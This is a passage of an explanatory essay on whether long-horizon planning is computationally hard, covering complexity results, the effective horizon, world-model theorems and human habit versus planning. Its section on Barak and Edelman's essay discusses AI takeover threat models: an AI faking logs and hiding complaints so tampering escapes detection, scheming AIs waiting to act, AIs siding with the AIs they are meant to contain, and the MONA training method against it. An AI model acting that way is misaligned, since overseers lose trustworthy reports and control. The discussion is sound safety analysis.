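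Restricting the actions makes planning easier, but it usually remains hard. If actions can make conditions true but never false, the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that no fast method solves them. Even with one precondition and one postcondition per action, planning is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The exact difficulty of this case was still open in February 2026, when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

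Hidden states make planning harder even if the planner can list them all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no general way to act optimally with only modest time and memory at run time. If so, stored planning is limited, because for some problems no amount of training would produce an optimal policy that takes little computation to run. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so one that delivers each parcel two minutes late could still take little computation. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, classified many variants with a limited number of steps. Some are provably intractable, and others are probably intractable because a fast method for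 them would overturn a widely held belief, such as that P and NP differ.

Without a limit on the number of steps, a planning problem can become unsolvable. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that whether a problem has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. The result applies when the agent has an infinite or indefinite horizon and only probabilistic information about the state. It does not apply to a robot with a ten-hour shift, because a fixed number of steps leaves a finite number of plans to check.

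Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that settling for a plan nearly as good as the best doesn't generally make planning easier. For several kinds of partially observed problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed factor of the best unless complexity classes such as P and NP are the same.

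An agent that can see the state can handle a huge number of states by sampling. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes a planner that tries each action several times in a simulator, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a fixed depth. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, even if there are 2^100 of them, but it grows exponentially with planning depth. Five actions sampled ten times each give 50 branches per step, which makes about 310 million branches at a depth of five and 98 quadrillion at a depth of ten. The paper also proves that, for some problems, every planner that learns about the world only through such a simulator needs computation that grows exponentially with depth.

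### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems apply to heuristic policies as well as to planners, so the intractability of planning doesn't imply that training will produce heuristic policies. Bylander notes that his results hold whether a planner deliberates, reacts or reuses old cases. If no fast method solves every STRIPS problem, no compact set of quick rules does either. A heuristic policy uses little compute but fails on some problems, and a planner can make the same tradeoff by stopping its search early.

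We can also infer little about typical tasks from the theorems, because typical tasks often have structure that a fast method can use. In the blocks world, a standard test problem, a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. It can always do this by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 100 moves for 50 blocks and requires no search. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The third step of the claim about compute, that policies that use less compute perform nearly as well, therefore holds in the blocks world if a few extra moves are acceptable, but not for a task like opening a combination lock, where a nearly correct sequence fails.

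### Splitting a problem into subgoals

Subgoals are one kind of structure that reduces the computation needed for planning. A 20-step problem with five actions per step has about 95 trillion possible sequences. Suppose the robot knows three places it must pass through on the way to the address, one every five steps. Counting the address, it has four subgoals and can plan each five-step stretch separately. That leaves 4 × 5^5 = 12,500 sequences to consider, almost eight billion times fewer. Doubling the trip to 40 steps, with eight known subgoals, only doubles this to 25,000, whereas without subgoals it would square the number of sequences.

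Finding the subgoals also takes computation. If each of the three intermediate places could be any of 400 junctions, there are 64 million possible lists of places. Checking 12,500 sequences for each list takes 800 billion checks, only about 120 times fewer than without subgoals. If the robot knows that the places must be among the city's ten bridges, there are 1,000 lists and the total falls to 12.5 million checks. A better algorithm would reuse work between lists, but knowing which places matter would still save a lot of computation. The robot can learn this on earlier trips, so the knowledge is a form of stored planning that reduces the computation needed for later planning but doesn't replace that planning.

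Bylander's results imply that finding subgoals can be as hard as planning. When an action has two preconditions, each becomes a subgoal and may need an action with two preconditions of its own. After ten rounds, one goal can become 1,024 subgoals. Choosing the smallest set of subgoals is hard even when each action has one precondition and one postcondition. Suppose the robot has to enter thirty buildings and can collect keys that each open several of them. Any set of keys that opens them all will do, but finding the smallest set is NP-complete.

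Subgoals can also conflict. The fastest route to the second bridge may use up the battery charge that the robot needs for the last stretch, so that the best plans for the separate stretches don't combine into a workable trip. The planner must either track the battery throughout, which makes each stretch harder to plan, or revise the plans when they don't fit together.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how far ahead a system must search to find good behaviour in deterministic tasks that researchers use. In the worst case for a task with A actions and T steps, only one sequence of actions earns any reward, and a learner has to try about half of the A^T sequences to have an even chance of finding it. With five actions and 20 steps, that means about 48 trillion attempts.

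Their measure is based on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which builds a sequence of actions one step at a time.

1. GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, it acts at random until the end of the task. It does this m times and averages the total reward.
3. It picks the sequence with the highest average and fixes that sequence's first action.
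4. It moves on to the next step and repeats the process until it has fixed all T actions.

GORP takes T² × A^k × m steps of experience, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Suppose that in a 20-step task with five actions, it is enough to try single actions (k = 1) with 25 random runs after each (m = 25). Then H is 1 + log₅ 25 = 3, and GORP needs 400 × 125 = 50,000 steps of experience. The worst case for a task of this size is about 950 trillion steps.

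Acting at random can be informative because good actions often help even an agent that acts badly afterwards. A robot that turns towards the address and then wanders is more likely to find it than one that turns away and then wanders. The reward can come late, because the robot keeps driving at random until the task ends, but a good first action has to improve the average result by enough to notice. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random driving almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is close to the full length of the task.

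To see how often random play reveals the best action, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 benchmark tasks with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. The tasks are 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of each task, up to tens of millions, to calculate exactly which actions were best. In 104 of the tasks, the best action at each step was the one with the highest average reward if the agent acted at random afterwards. Nearly all the other tasks needed only a few steps of exhaustive lookahead before the random actions.

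They also trained agents on these tasks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks where one step of lookahead was enough, but in only 15 of the other 51. Predictions based on the effective horizon were typically within a factor of about 31 of the experience PPO needed, whereas the worst-case formula was typically off by a factor of about 70 billion. For example, the effective horizon of the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway is at most 10.2, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million steps of experience to learn them, compared with a worst case of more than 10^25 for a task of that size.

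This is good evidence against the first step of the claim, that long planning takes a lot of compute, at least for tasks like these. Training can find the best actions with little search even when their outcomes lie 200 steps away. But the effective horizon measures how much experience learning takes, and GORP produces a fixed list of actions that needs no planning at run time. The results therefore also show that a policy can do well without comparing outcomes when it acts.

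It is unclear how far this extends beyond games. Game designers generally want players to be able to tell whether they are doing well, which probably keeps the effective horizon short. Founding a company may be closer to the combination lock, since random decisions after a good first one rarely lead to a profit. Developers can shorten the horizon by rewarding progress along the way, or by starting from a policy that already has some skill at the task. The effective horizon partly predicted how much each of these helped. Laidlaw and colleagues studied only deterministic tasks with a limited set of actions. Their measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to a similar one, which is much of what a neural network adds.

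### Tasks that need more computation per decision

*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) studies how much computation a policy needs each time it acts. It treats a policy as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and limits the policy's running time as a function of n, the number of bits in the state's description.

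The Policy Hierarchy Theorem concerns two time limits, g(n) and t(n), where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n) / log t(n), as n² does when t(n) is n³. For such limits, there is a decision process in which an optimal policy runs within a constant multiple of t(n), while every policy limited to g(n) earns arbitrarily less reward. The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, a classic result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

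1. Each state contains the code of a program, followed by padding that makes the state longer and so allows more time.
2. The agent answers yes or no. The correct answer is the opposite of the one the program would give if it ran on that same state.
3. A policy with the larger time limit can simulate the program and give the opposite answer.
4. A policy with the smaller limit is also a program, so some states contain its own code. Whatever it answers there is wrong.
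5. A wrong answer carries a penalty of any size one likes, so the fast policy's average reward can be as low as one likes.

The proof also assumes a maximum length for a policy's code, so that a fixed amount of padding gives the slower policy enough time to simulate any of the fast ones.

The theorem shows that a policy that uses little compute cannot always match one that uses more. But the task lasts only one step, so the extra compute is not used to look further ahead. The slower policy runs a program and reverses its answer, without comparing the outcomes of possible actions. The task is also very contrived. The proof guarantees failure only on states that contain the fast policy's own code. Even if codes had at most 100 bits, only about one starting state in 2.5 × 10^30 would contain a given policy's code. The average loss is large only because the penalty is enormous.

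For their long-horizon generalisation theorem, Ghugare and colleagues turn the puzzle into a task with many steps. Each correct answer removes one bit of padding, and a wrong answer ends the task. The agent earns a reward only if it removes all the padding. The training tasks have padding below a fixed length, so there are finitely many, and a fast policy can store all the answers. By the theorem, the best fast policy matches the optimal policy on every training task but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones.

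This undermines the third step of the claim for agents that face longer tasks than they trained on. However, training wouldn't necessarily select the policy that computes more, because both policies get the same training score. If training has any bias towards speed, it will select the policy that stores answers. For training to favor the other policy, a developer would have to notice the failures on longer tasks and add those tasks to the training. Even then, a policy could store the new answers too, until there were too many to store.

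The experiments used more ordinary tasks, 31 in all. In six of them, an agent either moved boxes around a grid or solved a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips the switches next to it. The other 25 came from OGBench, a collection that includes mazes and simulated robot arms. Ghugare and colleagues built a recurrent network that applies the same block of weights up to ten times before it acts, so it can compute more without more parameters. They compared it with an ordinary network of about the same size and a deep network with up to five times as many parameters.

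On the harder box and robot-arm tasks, performance rose up to tenfold as repetitions increased from one to ten, though on many of the grid tasks it peaked at five repetitions. The recurrent network solved 72 per cent of the training puzzles on the largest switch grid, while the other networks each solved less than 2 per cent. When the researchers trained agents on short tasks and tested them on longer ones, the recurrent network beat the ordinary network on every task and the deep network on most. More repetitions improved performance only slightly on the OGBench navigation tasks, so a delivery robot might gain less from them than a robot that packs boxes.

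Part of the gain came from how the networks computed, since the deep network used about twice as much computation as the recurrent one and still did worse on most tasks. Looping a block of the deep network's design did not produce the same gains either. These results fit the earlier argument about looped networks, though they don't show which procedure the recurrent network learned. Researchers have found plans inside recurrent networks trained on Sokoban, a similar box-pushing puzzle, but Ghugare and colleagues did not look for plans in theirs.

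The benefit also varied within a task. When an agent temporarily used one repetition instead of five, it lost the most reward in the first half of the task, when a mistake could leave it in a position it had not learned to recover from. The loss fell towards zero once most of the boxes were in place. This measure doesn't subtract anything for the extra computation used, so it is only part of the value of computation. But it suggests that an agent could save a lot of computation by using extra repetitions only at difficult moments. The networks in these experiments could not do that, because they used a fixed number of repetitions throughout each task.

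### What a general agent must know about its world

A planner needs to predict what its actions will do, and learning to do this in a complicated world takes a lot of compute. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that even a heuristic policy must have learned to make such predictions if it is good enough at a wide range of goals with several stages.

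*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. The agent accepts any goal that is a sequence of at most n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, or at least 80 per cent of it when δ = 0.2.

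Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose we want to know how often the robot meets a jam when it enters Bridge Street from a particular junction. We let it choose between two goals. The first is to turn left now and then enter Bridge Street from that junction 50 times, meeting a jam at most k times. The second is to turn right now and then make the same 50 entries, meeting a jam more than k times. A capable agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first turn shows which one it has chosen. We repeat the offer with larger values of k. If the robot switches from right to left when k reaches 15, jams occur on about 15 of the 50 entries, or 30 per cent.

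If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. With n = 5,001 it is within about 0.011, so using about a hundred times as many stages makes the maximum error ten times smaller. Even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it meets this standard on long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent therefore need not have learned them.

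Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents whose choices involve randomness and to partially observed worlds, provided that δ is less than one half. Cifuentes also showed that agents whose choices involve no randomness need to be good only at choices between two sequences, which leaves far fewer goals to master.

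An agent can have a world model in this sense without planning. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan. In the Bridge Street example, the person asking the questions does the inference. The robot could look up its first turn for each value of k in a stored table and follow a rule for getting back to Bridge Street, without predicting anything. The table can be short because the proof needs only about n goals for each transition.

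The goals in these proofs also require very little planning. In Cifuentes's version for partially observed worlds, an agent can do as well as possible by making the first choice and then moving at random forever. The goals have no deadline, so random movement eventually brings it back to the right street as often as necessary. The agent only has to reason about the first choice, and for that it only needs to know which total is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly, as almost every real agent must.

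Still, the theorem weakens one reason to expect heuristic policies to need less compute than planners. If a policy for many long goals has to learn how the world works anyway, the extra compute a planner needs is mainly for search. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract the world model from a capable agent and use it to make the agent safer. Developers could also use that model to add a planner to an agent that has none.

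## The argument that long plans gain little in an unpredictable world

Even with a good world model and plenty of compute, an agent can only plan for consequences it can predict. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that this limit comes early in business and politics. They describe large social systems as chaotic, so that beyond some horizon even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. AI's advantage over people should therefore be greatest in work that people can judge soon after the AI finishes it.

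Software and bridge designs are work of this kind, and Barak and Edelman call the goal of producing them short-term. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for doing this until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if, looking back, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what the agent did.

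They accept for the sake of argument that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that an AI takeover also requires that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. Otherwise people could use AIs with short-term goals to compete successfully against a long-term planner. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

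An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could understand the reason and check the results. An AI chief executive's strategy might be more like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by a huge tree of moves and countermoves. The firm would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

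### How far ahead prediction helps

In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. Suppose an error in the delivery robot's picture of the city's traffic doubles every ten minutes, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 100 times its starting size. The forecast then lasts

10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66 minutes.

Sensors ten times as accurate would extend this to about 100 minutes, and sensors a hundred times as accurate to about 133. A faster computer with the same sensors would not help once the robot had extracted all the useful information in their data. For traffic three hours from now, the robot might as well use the average for that time of day. This limit differs from undecidability because it comes from a lack of information about the present.

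Barak and Edelman illustrate the idea with a sketch of the skill needed to predict about as well as possible at each horizon. The required skill rises at first because more distant events take more data and analysis to predict. It then falls to what a simple rule requires once the horizon is so long that the system is unpredictable. Weather forecasting has a similar pattern, with heavy computation helping most for forecasts days to weeks ahead. The sketch does not plot measurements, and nobody has established how far ahead the drop would come for a company or a country.

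One commenter thought that the skill needed for the best possible prediction probably keeps rising with the horizon, rather than peaking as in the sketch, because even very chaotic systems usually have some hidden structure. In the commenter's version, the benefit of extra skill peaks at intermediate horizons, because everyone predicts well at short horizons and even the best possible prediction is poor at long ones. This version seems more plausible, and it still implies that extra intelligence helps less with distant events.

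Barak and Edelman's argument is separate from the cost claim, that planning takes too much compute. The value of computation is the improvement in a decision minus the cost of the thinking, and their argument concerns only the improvement. Suppose that planning one hour ahead saves the robot ten minutes, planning a second hour ahead saves one more minute, and planning a third saves nothing. If compute became a thousand times cheaper, planning the second hour might become worthwhile, but planning the third still wouldn't. Cheaper compute is therefore a good answer to the cost claim but doesn't address Barak and Edelman's argument. If they are right, their argument also strengthens the third step of the cost claim, that cheaper policies perform nearly as well.

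However, an agent that plans only one step ahead can still pursue a distant goal, like the robot with learned estimates of yearly profit. Barak and Edelman define a long-term goal as including the planning needed to achieve it, which makes this possibility easy to miss.

### What the Swedish scores can show

As evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use the average cognitive scores of Swedish men by occupation, which Dal Bó and colleagues took from army entrance tests. Barak and Edelman expect high scores to matter most in jobs with a medium-length horizon, such as medicine and law, and less in jobs that require long-term decisions.

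| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
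| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on the army's test than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the test's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group in which everyone scored 9 would average only two standard deviations above the mean.

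The scores also show who gets a job, not what makes someone good at it. Suppose companies pick the best one man in a thousand by some overall measure of suitability, and cognitive ability correlates at only 0.25 with that measure. The chosen men would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in ability, almost exactly the figure for heads of large companies. Ability could therefore matter a good deal and still produce this table, as long as experience, charisma and luck mattered too. In the table, chief executives' average score rises with company size, which is weak evidence that ability helps.

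The data cover only the human range, so they cannot show what a mind far outside it could do. Barak agreed in the discussion that he could not rule out a jump in performance at much higher levels of ability, though he saw no evidence for one. Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, and said the lack of good evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy was a major source of his uncertainty. He added that even if smarter chief executives did better, advice from short-term AIs might give human executives the same benefit.

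### Growth and planning on several timescales

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Its standard results apply to systems whose states stay within bounds and whose long-run probabilities don't depend on the starting state. Wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any physical limit, so an early advantage in them need not disappear. If one firm grows by 10 per cent a year and another by 7 per cent, after 30 years the first is about 17 times its original size and the second about 8 times. We can predict which firm will probably be larger without predicting its sales in any particular year.

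Barak replied that one can separate such a trend from the chaotic part. In his view, a fairly simple rule captures the trend, the rest is noise in the long run, and complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise. Kosoy found this suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. They agree that trends are predictable, so the remaining question is how much thought it takes to exploit them. "Reinvest the profits" is a simple rule, but working out which technology to invest in may take a lot of analysis.

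Kosoy also suggested how planning could work in a noisy world. Processes run on many timescales, and a planner can start with the slow ones and then move to faster ones. A delivery company might choose a depot site using ten-year population trends, hire drivers using seasonal demand, and let its delivery robots choose each turn. It would not need to predict a traffic jam three years ahead. This also takes much less compute than searching every sequence of turns, for the same reason that planning with known subgoals does.

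An agent can also prepare for events it can't predict. The robot can charge overnight without knowing tomorrow's addresses, because a full battery helps on almost any route, and it can change course at each junction as it learns more. Money, computers and allies are useful to an AI in the same way. One commenter argued that if elaborate long plans don't work, a very capable AI will use simple short ones where it has an advantage, such as breaking into as many computers as it can. Such a takeover would require some very strong short-term skills but little long-range forecasting.

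Barak answered that a power-seeking AI with no special advantage in long-term planning would be one more power-seeking actor in a world that already has many. Edelman similarly asked why an AI would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with short-term AIs of their own. This is a reasonable answer if those AIs stay loyal. An alignment researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, and who wrote the most detailed criticism in the discussion, thought they might not. People would come to rely on AIs to contain other AIs, and if most of the effective ones had long-term goals of their own, the AIs people relied on might side with the ones they were supposed to contain.

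### Long-term goals that nobody asked for

Barak and Edelman expect long horizons to make training harder too. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a fraction 0.95^H of its attempts reach the reward. That is about 60 per cent for ten steps and 0.6 per cent for a hundred. They therefore expect developers to train powerful AIs on short-term objectives, and argue that such training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if the goal is connected with the objective.

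Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future code. It could write one faulty test now, lose a little reward, and then pass every later test easily. They expect it not to, because training rewarded each task separately, not the total over many tasks. They point out that GPT-3, an early language model, similarly did not repeat "blah" forever, even though a few unlikely words at the start would have made its later words very easy to predict.

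The essay was written when reinforcement learning had little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check. This success went further than the essay's tone suggested, but it fits the prediction that AI would do best where evaluation is quick.

Sam Marks described an AI that learns from short-term feedback to produce long-term plans. It imitates business plans written by people, each labeled by quality, until its plans are as good as an expert's. Its goal covers only the text it is writing, so it has no reason to plan a takeover years ahead. But if it gathered resources in the ordinary course of its work, it might find that it could seize control of its computers, and do so without having planned to. Edelman thought this system was closer to a long-term agent. He asked why an accurate planner wouldn't include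 disempowering people in the earlier plans if doing so was predictably useful.

The critic who had worked at OpenAI gave a different route, in which developers lengthen an AI's goal horizon by correcting its misbehaviour.

1. A company rewards an AI programmer for how its software performs in the first hour of use, because running code reveals faults that reading it can miss.
2. The AI learns to fake logs and hide complaints during that hour.
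3. A month later the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it.
4. This training favours AIs that don't tamper, but it equally favours AIs that tamper only in ways the company won't discover within the month.

An AI of the latter kind has to care about what happens a month later, even though the company only wanted good code. The same selection can happen among existing AIs. If 95 per cent of them have short-term goals and tamper whenever it serves those goals, the company will catch and replace them, and keep the other 5 per cent, which have long-term goals and behave well while they wait. The critic put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem at 40 per cent if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time, but he called this a wild guess.

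Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore an obvious danger. Covering up tampering almost perfectly is very hard, so some of the damage would come to light, and the company using the AI would bear much of the cost. The critic answered that a company can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt its profits, and that this training lengthens the AI's planning horizon. The critic's reply is convincing, but only if companies choose that fix over a safer one.

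Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a safer training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The AI optimises only over the short term, and its reward includes an overseer's judgement of how good each action looks for the future. The AI therefore gains nothing from an early step that sets up later tampering, unless the overseer approves of that step. They tested MONA on language models in two-step tasks and on agents that could tamper with a sensor in a longer grid-world task. MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the overseer could not detect the cheating. This supports Barak and Edelman's hope that developers can keep horizons short, though the tests used much simpler settings than a company.

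The critic also raised scheming, and estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that it would become a serious problem that resists simple fixes. Edelman agreed that scheming was plausible, but said it would have to happen extremely consistently for his and Barak's hypothesis to be wrong, because people could use any powerful AIs that kept short-term goals. People would need to identify those AIs, and the critic doubted that they could. Carlsmith thinks the probability of goals that extend past an episode also depends on how long the episodes are and whether developers deliberately train for long tasks.

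### Testing AI forecasters and managers

One could test Barak and Edelman's argument by checking whether an AI running a business would beat a human manager with AI advisers, and whether its lead would shrink as the decisions became more long-term. Running a business profitably for a year would not be enough to refute them, since they grant that an AI that can do this may exist. Forecasting allows a similar test. If AI forecasters beat people by a wide margin on questions about next week but by almost nothing on questions about three years from now, that would support the argument, while a steady margin at every horizon would count against it. An average score over all questions can't distinguish these cases, and new three-year forecasts take three years to score. Testing a model on past events is faster, but the model may have read about the outcome in training.

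Simulated businesses can compress years into hours. In Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy, players must balance short-term profit against long-term competitive position, and researchers have begun to test language models on it. But a simulation's designer decides how predictable its market is, and an AI that works out the underlying rules may be able to plan further ahead than it could in a real market. Having an agent run a real shop avoids this problem, but the agent may lose money because it forgets orders or gives a discount to anyone who asks, and such losses are weak evidence about the limits of prediction.

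Barak and Edelman suggested studying how noise affects reinforcement learning in models of different complexity. For a more controlled test along these lines, researchers could train small and large models on the same task, then increase the noise and the horizon separately. If the argument is right, the large model's lead will shrink as each increases.

Even a small remaining advantage for long-term AIs could matter in a competitive market. One commenter thought an advantage equivalent to only 50 per cent more compute might be enough for almost everyone to adopt them, unless companies and regulators agreed that they were too dangerous to use.

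## Models and experiments on when people and animals plan

Even when the future is predictable, an agent has to decide whether planning is worth the computation. People and animals make this decision all the time, with slow brains and little working memory. Psychologists have measured how both respond when planning brings larger rewards or becomes harder.

### The value of computation

Standard decision theory describes an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, and it leaves out the work of finding that action. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the work back in. Resource-rational analysis asks which method of deciding is best for a mind that pays for its own thinking and can run only some methods. For a single decision, the best method is the one with the highest value of

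expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

The cost covers the time and mental resources the method uses, valued by what else the person could have done with them. A shopper who only compares prices may do better overall than one who imagines using each product in every possible situation, even if the second shopper makes a slightly better choice. The idea came from AI, where researchers had called a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine.

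One can apply the same comparison to each further step of thought:

value of computation = expected value of the decision after the step − expected value of the decision now − cost of the step.

Suppose that adding a d-th level of lookahead improves a decision by 16/2^d and takes c × 2^d in compute. The gain halves with each level because more distant consequences matter less to the choice, and the compute doubles because each possibility branches into two.

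| Level | Gain | Cost when c = 0.2 | Cost when compute is 16 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 12.8 | 0.8 |

The best planning depth is three levels at the higher price and five at the lower. A level is worth adding as long as 4^d is less than 16/c, so the price of compute has to fall to a quarter for each extra level. The first three levels improve the decision by 14 in total, and the next two add only 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore deepens planning, but slowly when the compute needed grows exponentially with depth.

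Stopping at the first level that isn't worth the extra computation works here because the gains shrink steadily. It can fail in chess, where a sacrifice may look bad for three moves and win on the fourth. An agent that considers only the benefit of the next step of thought would stop too early to find the win.

Working out the value of every possible thought would itself take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people never have to solve this problem, because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it for them. The solution may be a simple rule, such as taking the first option that is good enough. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) objects that this only moves the difficulty, and proves that the problem left to evolution is also intractable. Like the theorems on planning, this proof rules out a fast method that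 always works, but not good approximations. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's rules to be perfect, and say it is too early to know how close they come. In experiments where people judge which way most dots in a cloud are moving, they gather more evidence than they should to earn the most.

### Planning and habit

Psychologists divide control of behaviour into two kinds. In model-based control, a person or animal chooses by simulating outcomes with a model of the world, as a planner does. In model-free control, they choose by values stored from past reward, which is a kind of heuristic policy. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes model-free control as replacing computation with memory. A model-free delivery robot, for example, would keep a score for each turn at each junction and adjust it after every trip. If the city closed a bridge, the scores would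 stay the same until the robot had been delayed there a few times.

Researchers tell the two apart by making an outcome less attractive without letting the animal learn this from its own actions. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with illness, away from the lever, and later gave the rats the lever again. Rats with moderate training no longer pressed it, as one would expect if they predicted the result, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. Tricomi and colleagues found the same difference between people with little training and people with extensive training on a similar task.

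Forming a habit doesn't erase the ability to plan. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex, the infralimbic region, still respond to the value of the food after extensive training. Damage to a neighbouring region makes even briefly trained rats insensitive to the food's value. Habit and planning probably develop side by side and compete for control.

Studies of rats in mazes give more direct evidence that animals compare outcomes. Rats often pause at a junction and look back and forth, and rats that do this more learn better. During these pauses, neurons that normally fire when the rat is in a particular place fire in sequence, as though the rat were already running down one of the paths, and these sequences are related to the path it then takes. The pauses become rarer as the rat learns the maze.

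Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe two earlier theories of what determines whether an animal plans or acts from habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the more accurate system controls behavior. On this theory, habit eventually takes over because its stored values are poor at first but improve with experience. Keramati and colleagues proposed that an animal plans when the extra information is worth the effort of getting it, so habit can take over while it is still less accurate than planning.

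Suppose the robot's planner predicts trip times to within two minutes and its stored values to within three. Under the first theory, the robot should plan because its planner is more accurate. Under the second, the decision also depends on how often planning would change the turn. If planning changes one turn in twenty and saves four minutes when it does, it saves 12 seconds on average, so planning that takes 15 seconds isn't worthwhile. A computer twice as fast would make planning worthwhile under the second theory but would change nothing under the first. The claim that compute limits planning therefore depends on something like the second theory being true.

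Engineers have used the first idea too. In *A Novel Model for Arbitration Between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg (2019) gave a simulated robot arm a planning system, a habit system and a rule for switching between them. After the first two steps of each attempt, the arm acted on habit if its last prediction of reward had been accurate enough, and otherwise planned with its model. Once it had learned the task, it came to rely on habit. This shows that a switch based on reliability can work, though the researchers built it in by hand.

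### Making planning more rewarding

The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the standard test of how people divide control between planning and habit. In one version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. The first flies to a red planet 70 per cent of the time and to a purple planet otherwise, and the second has the reverse odds. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, each of which gives treasure with a probability that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

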